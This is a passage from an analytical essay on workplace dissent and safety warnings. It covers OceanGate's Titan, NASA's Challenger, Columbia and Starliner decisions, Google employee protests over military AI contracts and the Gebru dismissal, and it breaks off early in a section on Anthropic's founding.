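The engineering director who had attended Lochridge's meeting raised his own objection in 2019, and it succeeded. He testified to the Marine Board that the hull had been flexing too much and that he had refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition. Rush responded by scheduling more test dives. On 29 May, before one of them, a pilot shone a light behind the hull's lining and found a crack, which turned out to be about four feet long. The director told the company that it could not safely repair the hull. OceanGate cancelled the expedition, blamed problems with its support ship, and eventually scrapped the hull.

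Rush fired the engineering director soon afterwards. According to the director, Rush told him that two board members wanted someone to take responsibility for the hull and that it was not going to be Rush. The account of the refusal comes largely from the director himself, who had reason to present himself well after five deaths. The crack is well documented, though, and would have been a strong reason to cancel the expedition whatever he had said.

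If the engineering director's account is right, he stopped the expedition because Rush wanted his approval before proceeding, whereas Lochridge could only make recommendations. The engineering director's power lasted only as long as Rush kept somebody in the post. A later engineering director left in early 2023 because he thought the company was compromising safety too much. Rush did not replace him before that year's dives, which left vacant the one position whose holder had previously stopped an expedition.

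OceanGate scrapped the hull that Lochridge inspected and built a second one in 2021. The second hull was the one that imploded in 2023, so fixing the 26 items on his list would not in itself have saved anyone. A habit of taking such reports seriously might have saved lives, because the second hull also went into service with too little testing. Its test dives had gone no deeper than 170 metres before it carried passengers to the Titanic.

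### What the Marine Board concluded

The US Coast Guard's Marine Board called the deaths preventable and named eight primary causes, mostly failures of design, testing and maintenance. One was a toxic workplace in which OceanGate used firings of senior staff, and the threat of more, to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that a separate inquiry by the National Transportation Safety Board blamed faulty engineering and inadequate testing. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that dismisses its critics is more likely to miss engineering faults.

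Rush died in the accident, so he could not respond to the findings. A company spokesperson quoted in The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* offered condolences and said OceanGate had wound down and fully cooperated with the investigation.

Aldag and Fuller's warning about judging a process by its bad outcome applies here, because nearly all the testimony about the workplace dates from after the deaths. The evidence about Lochridge is less vulnerable to hindsight because his report, the termination letter, the emails to OSHA and Rush's own recording all date from 2018. However, Lochridge told OSHA that someone had cut 15 to 18 minutes from the copy of the recording he obtained, including a discussion of the viewport.

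### Was the problem size or the founder?

Lochridge could not realistically have appealed to OceanGate's board of directors. At the time of the accident, the board had six members, and Rush controlled most of the information they received. One member, a retired Coast Guard admiral who still considered Rush a hero, told the Marine Board that the directors worked by consensus and that he had never heard one of them oppose a plan at a meeting. The company's safety manual described a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the post, and several employees assumed that Rush did the job himself.

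Small size contributed to this. In a company of 30, one resignation can leave a department without a head, whereas a large manufacturer would normally have deputies and a separate safety office. Money was also short. Rush turned down a proposal to build another scale model for $100,000 to $150,000, although the earlier models had failed before reaching the required pressure. By 2023, the company was asking employees to go without pay for a time.

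Headcount does not explain why Lochridge's objection failed in 2018 and the engineering director's succeeded in 2019, since the company was probably about the same size in both years. OceanGate's staff were not unusually silent either, which is consistent with the survey finding that employees of small organisations report misconduct at least as often as those of large ones. Closeness among staff is an even weaker explanation, because two of the main departments could hardly bear to speak to each other. The case fits the groupthink experiments on domineering leaders better than Janis's account of close-knit groups.

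Rush's control therefore seems to explain the outcome better than headcount does, although the two are hard to separate completely. A founder can dominate a company of any size, but Rush could also be chief pilot and, in effect, safety officer only because OceanGate was very small.

OceanGate's history suggests a small company can accept an outside check. It had its first submersible, the steel-hulled Antipodes, certified by the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society. The industry letter credited such standards with much of the sector's good safety record over 40 years, and many of the firms behind that record were presumably small too. Rush could fire an engineering director or leave the post empty, but not fire a classification society's inspectors. He avoided that constraint by never having Titan certified.

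## NASA: Challenger, Columbia and the formal right to dissent

The American space agency NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. Before each accident, engineers had worried about the fault that destroyed the shuttle. They had far more support from colleagues than Lochridge had at OceanGate, but their concerns had to pass through far more people to reach the final decision-makers. NASA had very roughly 20,000 employees at the time of each accident, and its contractors employed many more. After Columbia, NASA created a formal procedure for dissent, and a faulty Boeing spacecraft put it to a difficult test in 2024.

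### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, made the shuttle's two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each rocket's segments. On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for launch time in Florida was about 26°F (−3°C). Cold stiffens rubber, so they feared the seals would close too slowly to hold back hot gas.

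The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs that evening from testimony. In a first call at 5:45 p.m., the engineers spoke to two managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters. Judson Lovingood understood them to be recommending a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided against it.

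A second call at 8:45 p.m. linked 34 people at three sites. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, soot had blown past the first of the two seals in a joint. Someone objected that soot had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the recovered boosters, replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

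George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. But Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol therefore had a veto in practice, and its programme manager, Joe Kilminster, had just used it by declining to recommend a launch. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to confer.

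About ten engineers and four managers in Utah discussed the launch for about half an hour with the telephone line muted. Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. The most senior manager, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch.

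Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had somehow ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail. Thiokol could not have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, by then a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held even on the day of the accident.

When the line reopened at 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly believed that managers were entitled to decide after hearing an engineer, and he felt he had done all he could. The managers at the other end had not heard the discussion in Utah, so they could easily take the silence for agreement.

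One Thiokol employee, Allan McDonald, kept objecting. He represented the company at the launch site, and he told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. They told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

### How the warning shrank

| Time | Who told whom | What they said about the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 8:45 p.m. | Thiokol's engineers to Marshall | Do not launch below 53°F |
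| 11:00 p.m. | Thiokol's managers to Marshall | Cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive, so launch |
| 11:30 p.m. | Mulloy and Reinartz to Aldrich | Nothing (they discussed the recovery ships and the ice) |
| 5:00 a.m. | Mulloy and Reinartz to Marshall's director | Thiokol had a concern, now resolved |
| 9:00 a.m. | Mission managers' final meeting | Apparently nothing |

Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. and broke apart 73 seconds later. The launch director, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, and Aldrich all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. That is easy to say after a disaster, but the minimum-temperature rule he cited would have been simple to apply.

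Mulloy argued in his defence that nobody had broken a launch rule and that his level of management resolved many problems without referring them to Aldrich. Some filtering is unavoidable in a large organisation, but the people doing it here had argued against the warning all evening, so its loss, like that of Szilard's petition, was not random.

Objectors can also soften a warning themselves. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, was worried that morning about ice on the launch pad. Its division president told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. His vice president in Florida told the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean that the ice added a small risk, and did not hear a request to stop the launch. The Rogers Commission agreed with him that the advice was ambiguous. Although ice did not cause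 the accident, the Commission still thought the decision to launch in those conditions questionable.

Thiokol moved McDonald and Boisjoly to other duties after they testified. Under pressure from Congress, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly went on sick leave and never returned to his old work.

### Vaughan's explanation

In the popular account of the Challenger launch, the engineers knew the danger and their managers overruled them to please a customer. The Rogers Commission came close to this account, though it also criticised Marshall's habit of keeping serious problems to itself. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

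Vaughan argued that the managers mostly followed the rules, and that the problem had built up over years. The original design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When some came back eroded, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next, slightly worse case against the last one they had accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She also pointed to structural secrecy, where information gets hidden in a large organisation without anyone meaning to hide it. Specialists see only their own part of the work, and after each review a shorter summary goes to people who know less about the details.

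Much of the testimony fits this account. Boisjoly's main chart that evening came unchanged from an earlier presentation and included Thiokol's reasons for still being willing to fly, so he was arguing against a position he had helped to justify. Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the reports that would have alerted Aldrich's office were never written. Mulloy had also waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of O-ring damage, for six flights in a row before Challenger's last, and neither Aldrich nor his superior knew the restriction existed.

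Vaughan's theory works less well for the engineers who had stopped regarding the damage as normal. The Online Ethics Center reproduces an earlier memo in which Boisjoly described his "honest and very real fear" that NASA could lose a flight unless Thiokol set up a team to fix the joint. His department manager also signed it. Years of gradual acceptance also cannot explain why Lund recommended one thing before the half-hour break and agreed to the opposite after it. The popular version seems closer to the truth about that break. The theory better explains why Marshall found the warning unconvincing and why nobody above Marshall thought to ask.

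### Columbia: three requests for photographs

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. In *Decision-making during the flight*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

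| Who asked | Whom they asked | Where the request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the group studying the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, on 17 January | Hale contacted a defence official on 22 January, and NASA cancelled the request that morning |
| Bob White, a contractor's manager with staff on the damage team | Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager, on 21 January | Austin made enquiries with the military, which ended with the same cancellation |
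| Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the damage team | Paul Shack, a manager in Rocha's own engineering directorate, on 21 January | Shack told Rocha the next day that the shuttle programme was not asking for images |

The engineers' request for photographs became dissent on 22 January, when the managers had refused it and the engineers still thought them wrong. The refusal came from Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. She asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and none knew of one, but she did not ask the damage team. Ham later said she had not known that the team wanted pictures, although the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thinks Austin had mentioned the concerns of White's staff to her.

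The team then heard that it would have to show a "mandatory need" for the images. Its members could not say what that meant. They could not justify the images without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the images to find that out. They also took the refusal as a final answer to their own request, when it was partly a response to Hale's telephone call.

Rocha drafted an email to his managers that called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and reminded them of the NASA posters urging employees to speak up about anything unsafe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, explaining afterwards that he did not want to jump the chain of command. A day later, a colleague in mission operations offered to try to get the images another way, but Rocha declined because the same managers would still have had to agree. According to CBS News, he later told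 reporters that he regretted not speaking up at a meeting of managers.

On 24 January, the damage team presented its analysis to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team had used a computer model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The team concluded that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain this was. An hour later, McCormack summarised the findings aloud for the Mission Management Team without showing the team's charts, and nobody asked a technical question. Flight controllers had already told the crew that there was no cause for concern.

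Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February. Furniss reported that the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress it was unknown whether photographs would have saved the crew.

The managers had a better case than this outcome suggests, since the team formally concluded that it had not found a safety problem. But the managers had also made it hard for the team to find one. Ham herself had doubts about the foam. In an email on 21 January, she called NASA's reasons for flying after an earlier foam loss "lousy". She seems to have been concerned that the next mission would be delayed if those reasons failed, rather than about the crew already in orbit.

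### What the Board found about silence

NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this was not true in practice. During the flight, two safety officials heard about a possible request for images and took no action. One of them, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

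The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which had scheduled Vaughan to speak at one of its hearings, also found the process she had described. Foam had fallen off before without destroying a shuttle, and at a formal review one mission earlier, officials had classed foam loss as an accepted risk. An engineer who now called it dangerous would have contradicted that review, and many of the people involved had taken part in it.

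Official channels did as much harm at NASA as they had under General Groves, though nobody at NASA was trying to suppress a petition. Hale and Austin had contacted the military without going through the designated officer, so their requests looked like a breach of procedure. After the cancellation, a NASA liaison officer asked the military to confirm future requests through the proper channels before spending anything on them. Rocha did use his own chain of command and received a second-hand refusal. He does not appear to have been threatened, and deference was enough to stop him from sending the email.

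### Technical authority and the written dissent

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority to verify launch readiness and oversee waivers, as Spaceflight Now reported. NASA's eventual version has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, who work alongside a project but answer to their own superiors, up to NASA's chief engineer, safety chief and chief medical officer. A project manager cannot waive a technical requirement without the agreement of whoever is responsible for that requirement.

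NASA also wrote a dissent procedure into its rules for managing space projects. In outline, it works like this.

1. Someone who disagrees with a decision chooses whether to support it anyway or to dissent formally. Formal dissent is for disagreements serious enough to need prompt review by higher management.
2. The two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, each position and the reasons for it, and what each side recommends.
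3. They send it to the next level of management, on both the project side and the technical side, and notify the level above that. If time is short, they can present the case in person and write it up afterwards.
4. The manager who decides puts the decision in writing for the dissenter, and it becomes part of the project's record.
5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal upward one level at a time, as far as the head of NASA.

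The joint document makes it harder for a manager to report "do not launch" as "a concern, now resolved", and the compulsory notice means that one person in Reinartz's position can no longer keep a dispute from everyone above. The procedure may still not have saved Challenger, because the decisive argument took place inside a contractor, and Boisjoly thought his managers had a right to overrule him. It might not have helped Rocha either, since he used neither of the two routes already open to him, and filing a formal dissent takes more courage than sending an email.

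The formal right to dissent seems to have changed what senior people were willing to say. In 2006, O'Connor and NASA's chief engineer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the remaining risk from foam. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, listened to them, gave his reasons and launched anyway. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the flight ended safely. Their objection succeeded by the lenient standard of receiving a reasoned answer. It was also a big change for O'Connor, who had deferred to the shuttle's managers three years earlier.

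### Starliner, 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and the crew could dock only after four of them recovered. For the rest of the summer, NASA and Boeing debated whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner. On 24 August, NASA decided to bring it back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

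NASA appeared to have learned from Challenger and Columbia when it debated Starliner. During the debate, its safety chief, Russ DeLoach, spoke of "combating organizational silence", according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*. Steve Stich, manager of the programme responsible for Starliner, said afterwards that the final decision was unanimous and the discussions were tense but not heated. In early 2025, NASA's outside safety panel commended the agency's handling of the mission, Richard Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*.

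Investigators who interviewed 66 people for NASA heard a very different account. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes witnesses who remembered yelling in meetings, including one who described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some believed they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal 38 years earlier.

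The investigators used DeLoach's phrase, "organizational silence", for what happened when managers seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes an interviewee: "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." The technical authorities, whose job was to prevent this, felt that the programme undervalued or ignored them. Senior officials had to intervene before the programme completed the extra analysis they wanted.

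NASA published the findings in February 2026 and classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap. It acknowledged that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. The published quotations are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell what happened afterwards to the people who objected.

During the Starliner mission there were rumours of formal dissents. Officials replied that NASA had not yet decided anything, so there was nothing to dissent from. This was correct, but it shows a weakness in the procedure, which starts only once there is a decision. People were giving up weeks earlier because they thought they knew what the decision would be. It was also unclear who would make it. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports the panel's view that NASA should have declared a mishap or a close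 call soon after docking. That would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation, without depending on any individual's willingness to object.

According to NASA, the panel repeated the recommendation in its next annual report and listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Budget cuts may make the problem worse. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that a loss of experienced people will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and that the panel warned the agency is losing the technical oversight it needs.

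### Which failures came from size

NASA's size helped the objectors. NASA and its contractors had many specialists who noticed the cold O-rings and the foam within hours. Rocha's whole team backed his request. On Starliner, several parts of NASA outside the programme could refuse to go along with it, and a company of 30 people with one founder could hardly have had that many independent groups.

The reversal at Thiokol, however, had little to do with size. Four managers overruled engineers who were in the room with them, showing them photographs, and the same thing could have happened in a firm of twenty. Size mattered in what followed, as Aldrich could remain unaware of the dispute only because Mulloy and Reinartz were between him and Thiokol in the reporting chain. In 2003, Ham tried to find out who wanted the images by asking several managers, but she did not reach any of the people who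 wanted them, whom she would probably have known by name in a small laboratory.

Investigators also study an unrepresentative sample of cases. Managers at Mulloy's level settled many problems without telling Aldrich, and no commission examined the ones they settled correctly. The three cases can show how a large organisation loses a warning, but not how often this happens.

Starliner ended better than the shuttle flights, even though NASA was still very large and people still fell silent. The technical authorities deserve some of the credit, but NASA also had most of a summer to decide, whereas Thiokol had one evening. NASA also had another spacecraft to bring the crew home. By contrast, Ham had told colleagues in 2003 that not much could be done about a damaged wing, so she had little reason to want a photograph of it.

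## Google: objections inside a very large company, 2018–2026

Google is several times larger than NASA. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017, nearly 99,000 a year later and more than 180,000 at the end of 2024. Employees who objected to Google's decisions could therefore find hundreds or thousands of colleagues to sign a letter. Most of their objections were about what customers, especially armed forces, might do with Google's AI, and no accident or inquiry has shown who was right.

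### The petition against Project Maven

Google had a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In early 2018, employees began circulating a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Software Ethics Casebook quotes their statement that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology.

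By mid-May, about 4,000 employees had signed and about a dozen were resigning, according to *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018). Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than a thousand AI researchers signed an open letter of support.

On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew the contract or pursue similar ones, as Bloomberg News reported in *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google then published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. It isn't clear how many executives took part in either decision.

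Only 4 or 5% of the workforce signed the petition, but within months it reached the top of a huge company and changed a decision. Google let the contract run out but left itself room for other military work, so the employees who signed did not get everything they wanted. A petition with 4,000 names is much harder for managers to play down than one engineer's warning, which they can summarise as "a concern, now resolved".

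Google's managers may also have learned from the episode. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

### Timnit Gebru and the disputed paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, perhaps a dozen researchers in a company that employed about 135,000 people by the end of 2020. That year, Gebru wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI that now runs chatbots. Her co-authors were four other Google employees and several outsiders, according to TechTarget. The paper highlighted racial bias in such models, and Google was already using one in its search engine, as Fortune (2020) reported.

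Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that it "ignored too much relevant research", including work on how to reduce the problems it described. He also complained that the authors had given one day's notice for an internal review that was supposed to take two weeks. Gebru called the review opaque and irregular.

Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her the names of everyone consulted in the review and their exact feedback. Dean wrote in an email that Gebru would otherwise leave and "work on an end date", and that Google respected "her decision to resign" (quoted in Dice, 2020). Gebru says Google fired her. Data Center Dynamics reports that the company accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her email.

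Dean's own wording makes "resignation" a questionable description, because someone who offers to work on an end date has not yet chosen one. His criticism of the paper is harder to judge, since a company may reasonably set a standard for research published under its name. But a conference's reviewers usually deal with missing references, and the paper appeared at a conference in March 2021.

Gebru's objection reached the people who had made the decision. Dean wrote that he and Megan Kacholia, a vice president, had decided about the paper, and both dealt with Gebru's demands directly. As at OceanGate, the decision-makers understood the objection, and the person who raised it lost her job within days.

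Gebru found far more allies than Lochridge did, but Google did not reinstate her. By 4 December, two days after her departure, 591 Google employees had signed a petition supporting her. With outside supporters, the total soon passed 2,000, according to *Thousands petition Google for more answers on departed researcher* (2020). Some computer scientists also refused to review Google's papers, VentureBeat (2020) reported. Conferences depend on volunteer reviewers, and Google submitted more papers to AI conferences than anyone else.

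### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, continued to criticise how Google had treated Gebru. In January 2021, the company locked her out of its systems, and on 19 February it fired her. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly used a program to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. She said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal.

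Both accounts could be true, because copying files can break a rule whatever the reason. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have dismissed a less troublesome manager for the same thing, but the company's record already invited suspicion. Fortune (2020) reported that, on the day Gebru left, the US National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally dismissing workers who had helped to organise two earlier protests.

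The Ethical AI team supported its leaders. One member, Alex Hanna, publicly disputed the claim that Gebru had resigned, and the team wrote to Pichai to demand her return. Samy Bengio, who managed both women, publicly sided with Gebru and left Google in April. This fits the federal survey's finding that close teams support a member who challenges people outside the team. But the team's support could not protect either woman from vice presidents with the power to dismiss her.

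The dispute led to some changes in procedure. Dean said in December 2020 that Google was working to improve its review of papers. In February 2021, he told staff that the company would handle sensitive departures differently, and research managers promised a questionnaire to identify risky papers so that most others could skip extra vetting. These changes addressed the complaint that the review was unpredictable, but Google's managers still decided what its researchers could publish.

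### DeepMind and the Pentagon contract

Google bought DeepMind, the AI laboratory that builds its Gemini models, in 2014 after promising that the laboratory's AI would never serve military purposes. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations, according to TIME. They made up about 5% of the laboratory, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*, which implies a headcount of about 4,000. The contracts belonged to Google's cloud business, so the signatories were objecting to another division's decisions. Google took no decisive action. Its AI principles had included a promise not to build weapons, which it removed in February 2025.

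A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a campaign to stop Google from agreeing. Turner, a research scientist, posted his objections in the laboratory's discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. The hearts showed him who his allies were, and he wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal.

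Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a seven-member body to review military work. After failing to get it through his managers, he sent it to Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They sent Turner to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but expected an answer to take months. A chief executive with thousands of employees has to delegate, so the proposal stalled among his staff even though Turner had taken it directly to him.

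Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would not accept such terms. In late April, news broke that it had. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The letter later drew about a thousand signatures. The contract states that the Pentagon "should not" use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording is not enforceable. In a memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

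Turner is a disappointed campaigner who resigned over the deal, and he concedes that there may have been a legitimate reason for the silence about his proposal. Other reporting supports his account of the main events. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the contract, because Google had never clearly announced it.

### Leaving, and being forbidden to criticise

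Several other employees resigned publicly. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, combined sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the deal. She left in October and sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, resigned the same month over what he saw as inadequate oversight of military uses. Dean left in August to found a start-up, but no public evidence connects his departure to the contract.

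These resignations had little apparent effect on the company. An employee quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) said that early-career workers could replace those who left. Another described colleagues who thought, "it's a big company. What do you expect to change?" Before his campaign, Turner had similarly guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that the threat of losing about ten people who were hard to replace might sway Pichai.

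Liguori also spoke to the BBC despite a non-disparagement agreement that bars her for life from criticising the company. Dozens of DeepMind staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Radar Digital reported in *Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new recruits, but the older contracts remain in dispute. A spokesperson told the BBC that Google has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation, but Liguori said people there still feared retaliation.

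### The union campaign

In May 2026, DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions. Their demands included an end to the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries. Fortune (2026) reported that members of one union had backed the move by 98%, though union members are not a representative sample of the laboratory. Google declined on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

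The talks did not satisfy the unions. On 12 November, they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot that would bind the company. About 1,000 staff would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

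Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the organisers want a right to refuse work on certain projects for ethical reasons. This would protect individual objectors better than a petition does, because they would not have to persuade an executive each time. It would not by itself stop a project that other employees were willing to work on. The company's size helps because a union needs enough members to pay for officials and lawyers who don't work for the company.

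### Why 2018 went differently

| Campaign | Signatures from Google staff | Rough share of staff | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | 4,000 | 4–5% of Alphabet | Did not renew the contract |
| Support for Gebru, 2020 | 591 in two days | 0.4% of Alphabet | Did not reinstate her, adjusted its review process |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | Nearly 200 | 5% of DeepMind, 0.1% of Alphabet | Took no decisive action |
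| Letter on classified work, 2026 | 600, later 1,000 | 0.3–0.5% of Alphabet | Signed the contract |

The Maven petition, the only campaign that clearly reversed a decision, had by far the most signatures. The counts are not quite comparable, because it circulated for months, whereas the 2026 letter had only a short time before Google signed. A few hundred people can also be a serious faction in a laboratory of 4,000 but barely noticeable in the company that owns it.

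Google's employees can still organise on a large scale. In July 2026, union leaders delivered 4,500 signatures on a petition for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). More people may sign when their own jobs are at stake, and fear of layoffs could discourage them from objecting to anything else.

Circumstances outside Google had also changed. In 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar military terms, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused. Turning down the Pentagon would have harmed Google more than dropping Maven had, so a petition with the same number of signatures might have failed this time. Nobody can tell from one success, under one set of conditions, how much the 4,000 signatures contributed.

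Google's size gave objectors allies, press coverage and sympathisers at other institutions, but it also made most objectors easy to replace. Their influence extended beyond the contracts they stopped. In March 2026, the New York Times reported, in an article Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven eight years earlier. Google also withdrew from bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently after an internal ethics review, even though it had already dropped its written promise not to build weapons.

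## Anthropic: from a group of departing objectors to a large company

The employees who resigned from Google over military contracts mostly left one by one, and the company could replace them. OpenAI, by contrast, lost several senior researchers together around the end of 2020. They founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable AI models. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees by early 2026, and two of its own researchers publicly resigned that year.

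### The split from OpenAI

OpenAI had only about 120 employees in early 2020, according to the journalist Karen Hao in MIT Technology Review. That June it began selling access to GPT-3, a language model far larger than any it had built. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, had led much of the work on the model, and his sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy. They could take an objection directly to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and to the few other people who ran the laboratory.

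Accounts differ on what the group objected to. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that its members had believed models would keep improving as they grew, but that growth alone would not make them safe. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had objected to how OpenAI went about selling AI and making its deal with Microsoft, not to either in itself. He thought it unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when one could leave and pursue one's own. Olson writes more bluntly in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety* that the founders thought OpenAI was too blasé about safety.

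OpenAI announced the departures in December 2020 without mentioning any disagreement. It said the leavers planned a project focused less on products and more on research, and that Altman looked forward to working with them. Later books by Hao and by Keach Hagey describe quarrels, including over how quickly to release GPT-3 and whether Altman could be trusted.

Evidence from Musk v. Altman, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, also points to a struggle for control. In October 2025, lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about a memo he wrote in 2023. By that account, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have another co-founder, Greg Brockman, dismissed, and Altman had neither accepted nor refused. Sutskever testified about five years after the quarrel, and he had stayed at OpenAI when the group left. Even if the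 account is accurate, it doesn't show that safety was a pretext, because whoever runs the research largely decides how cautious it will be.

The group had therefore raised its objections internally before leaving, and they had reached the people who could act on them. It is much less clear whether the group ever got a reasoned answer.

### What leaving together achieved

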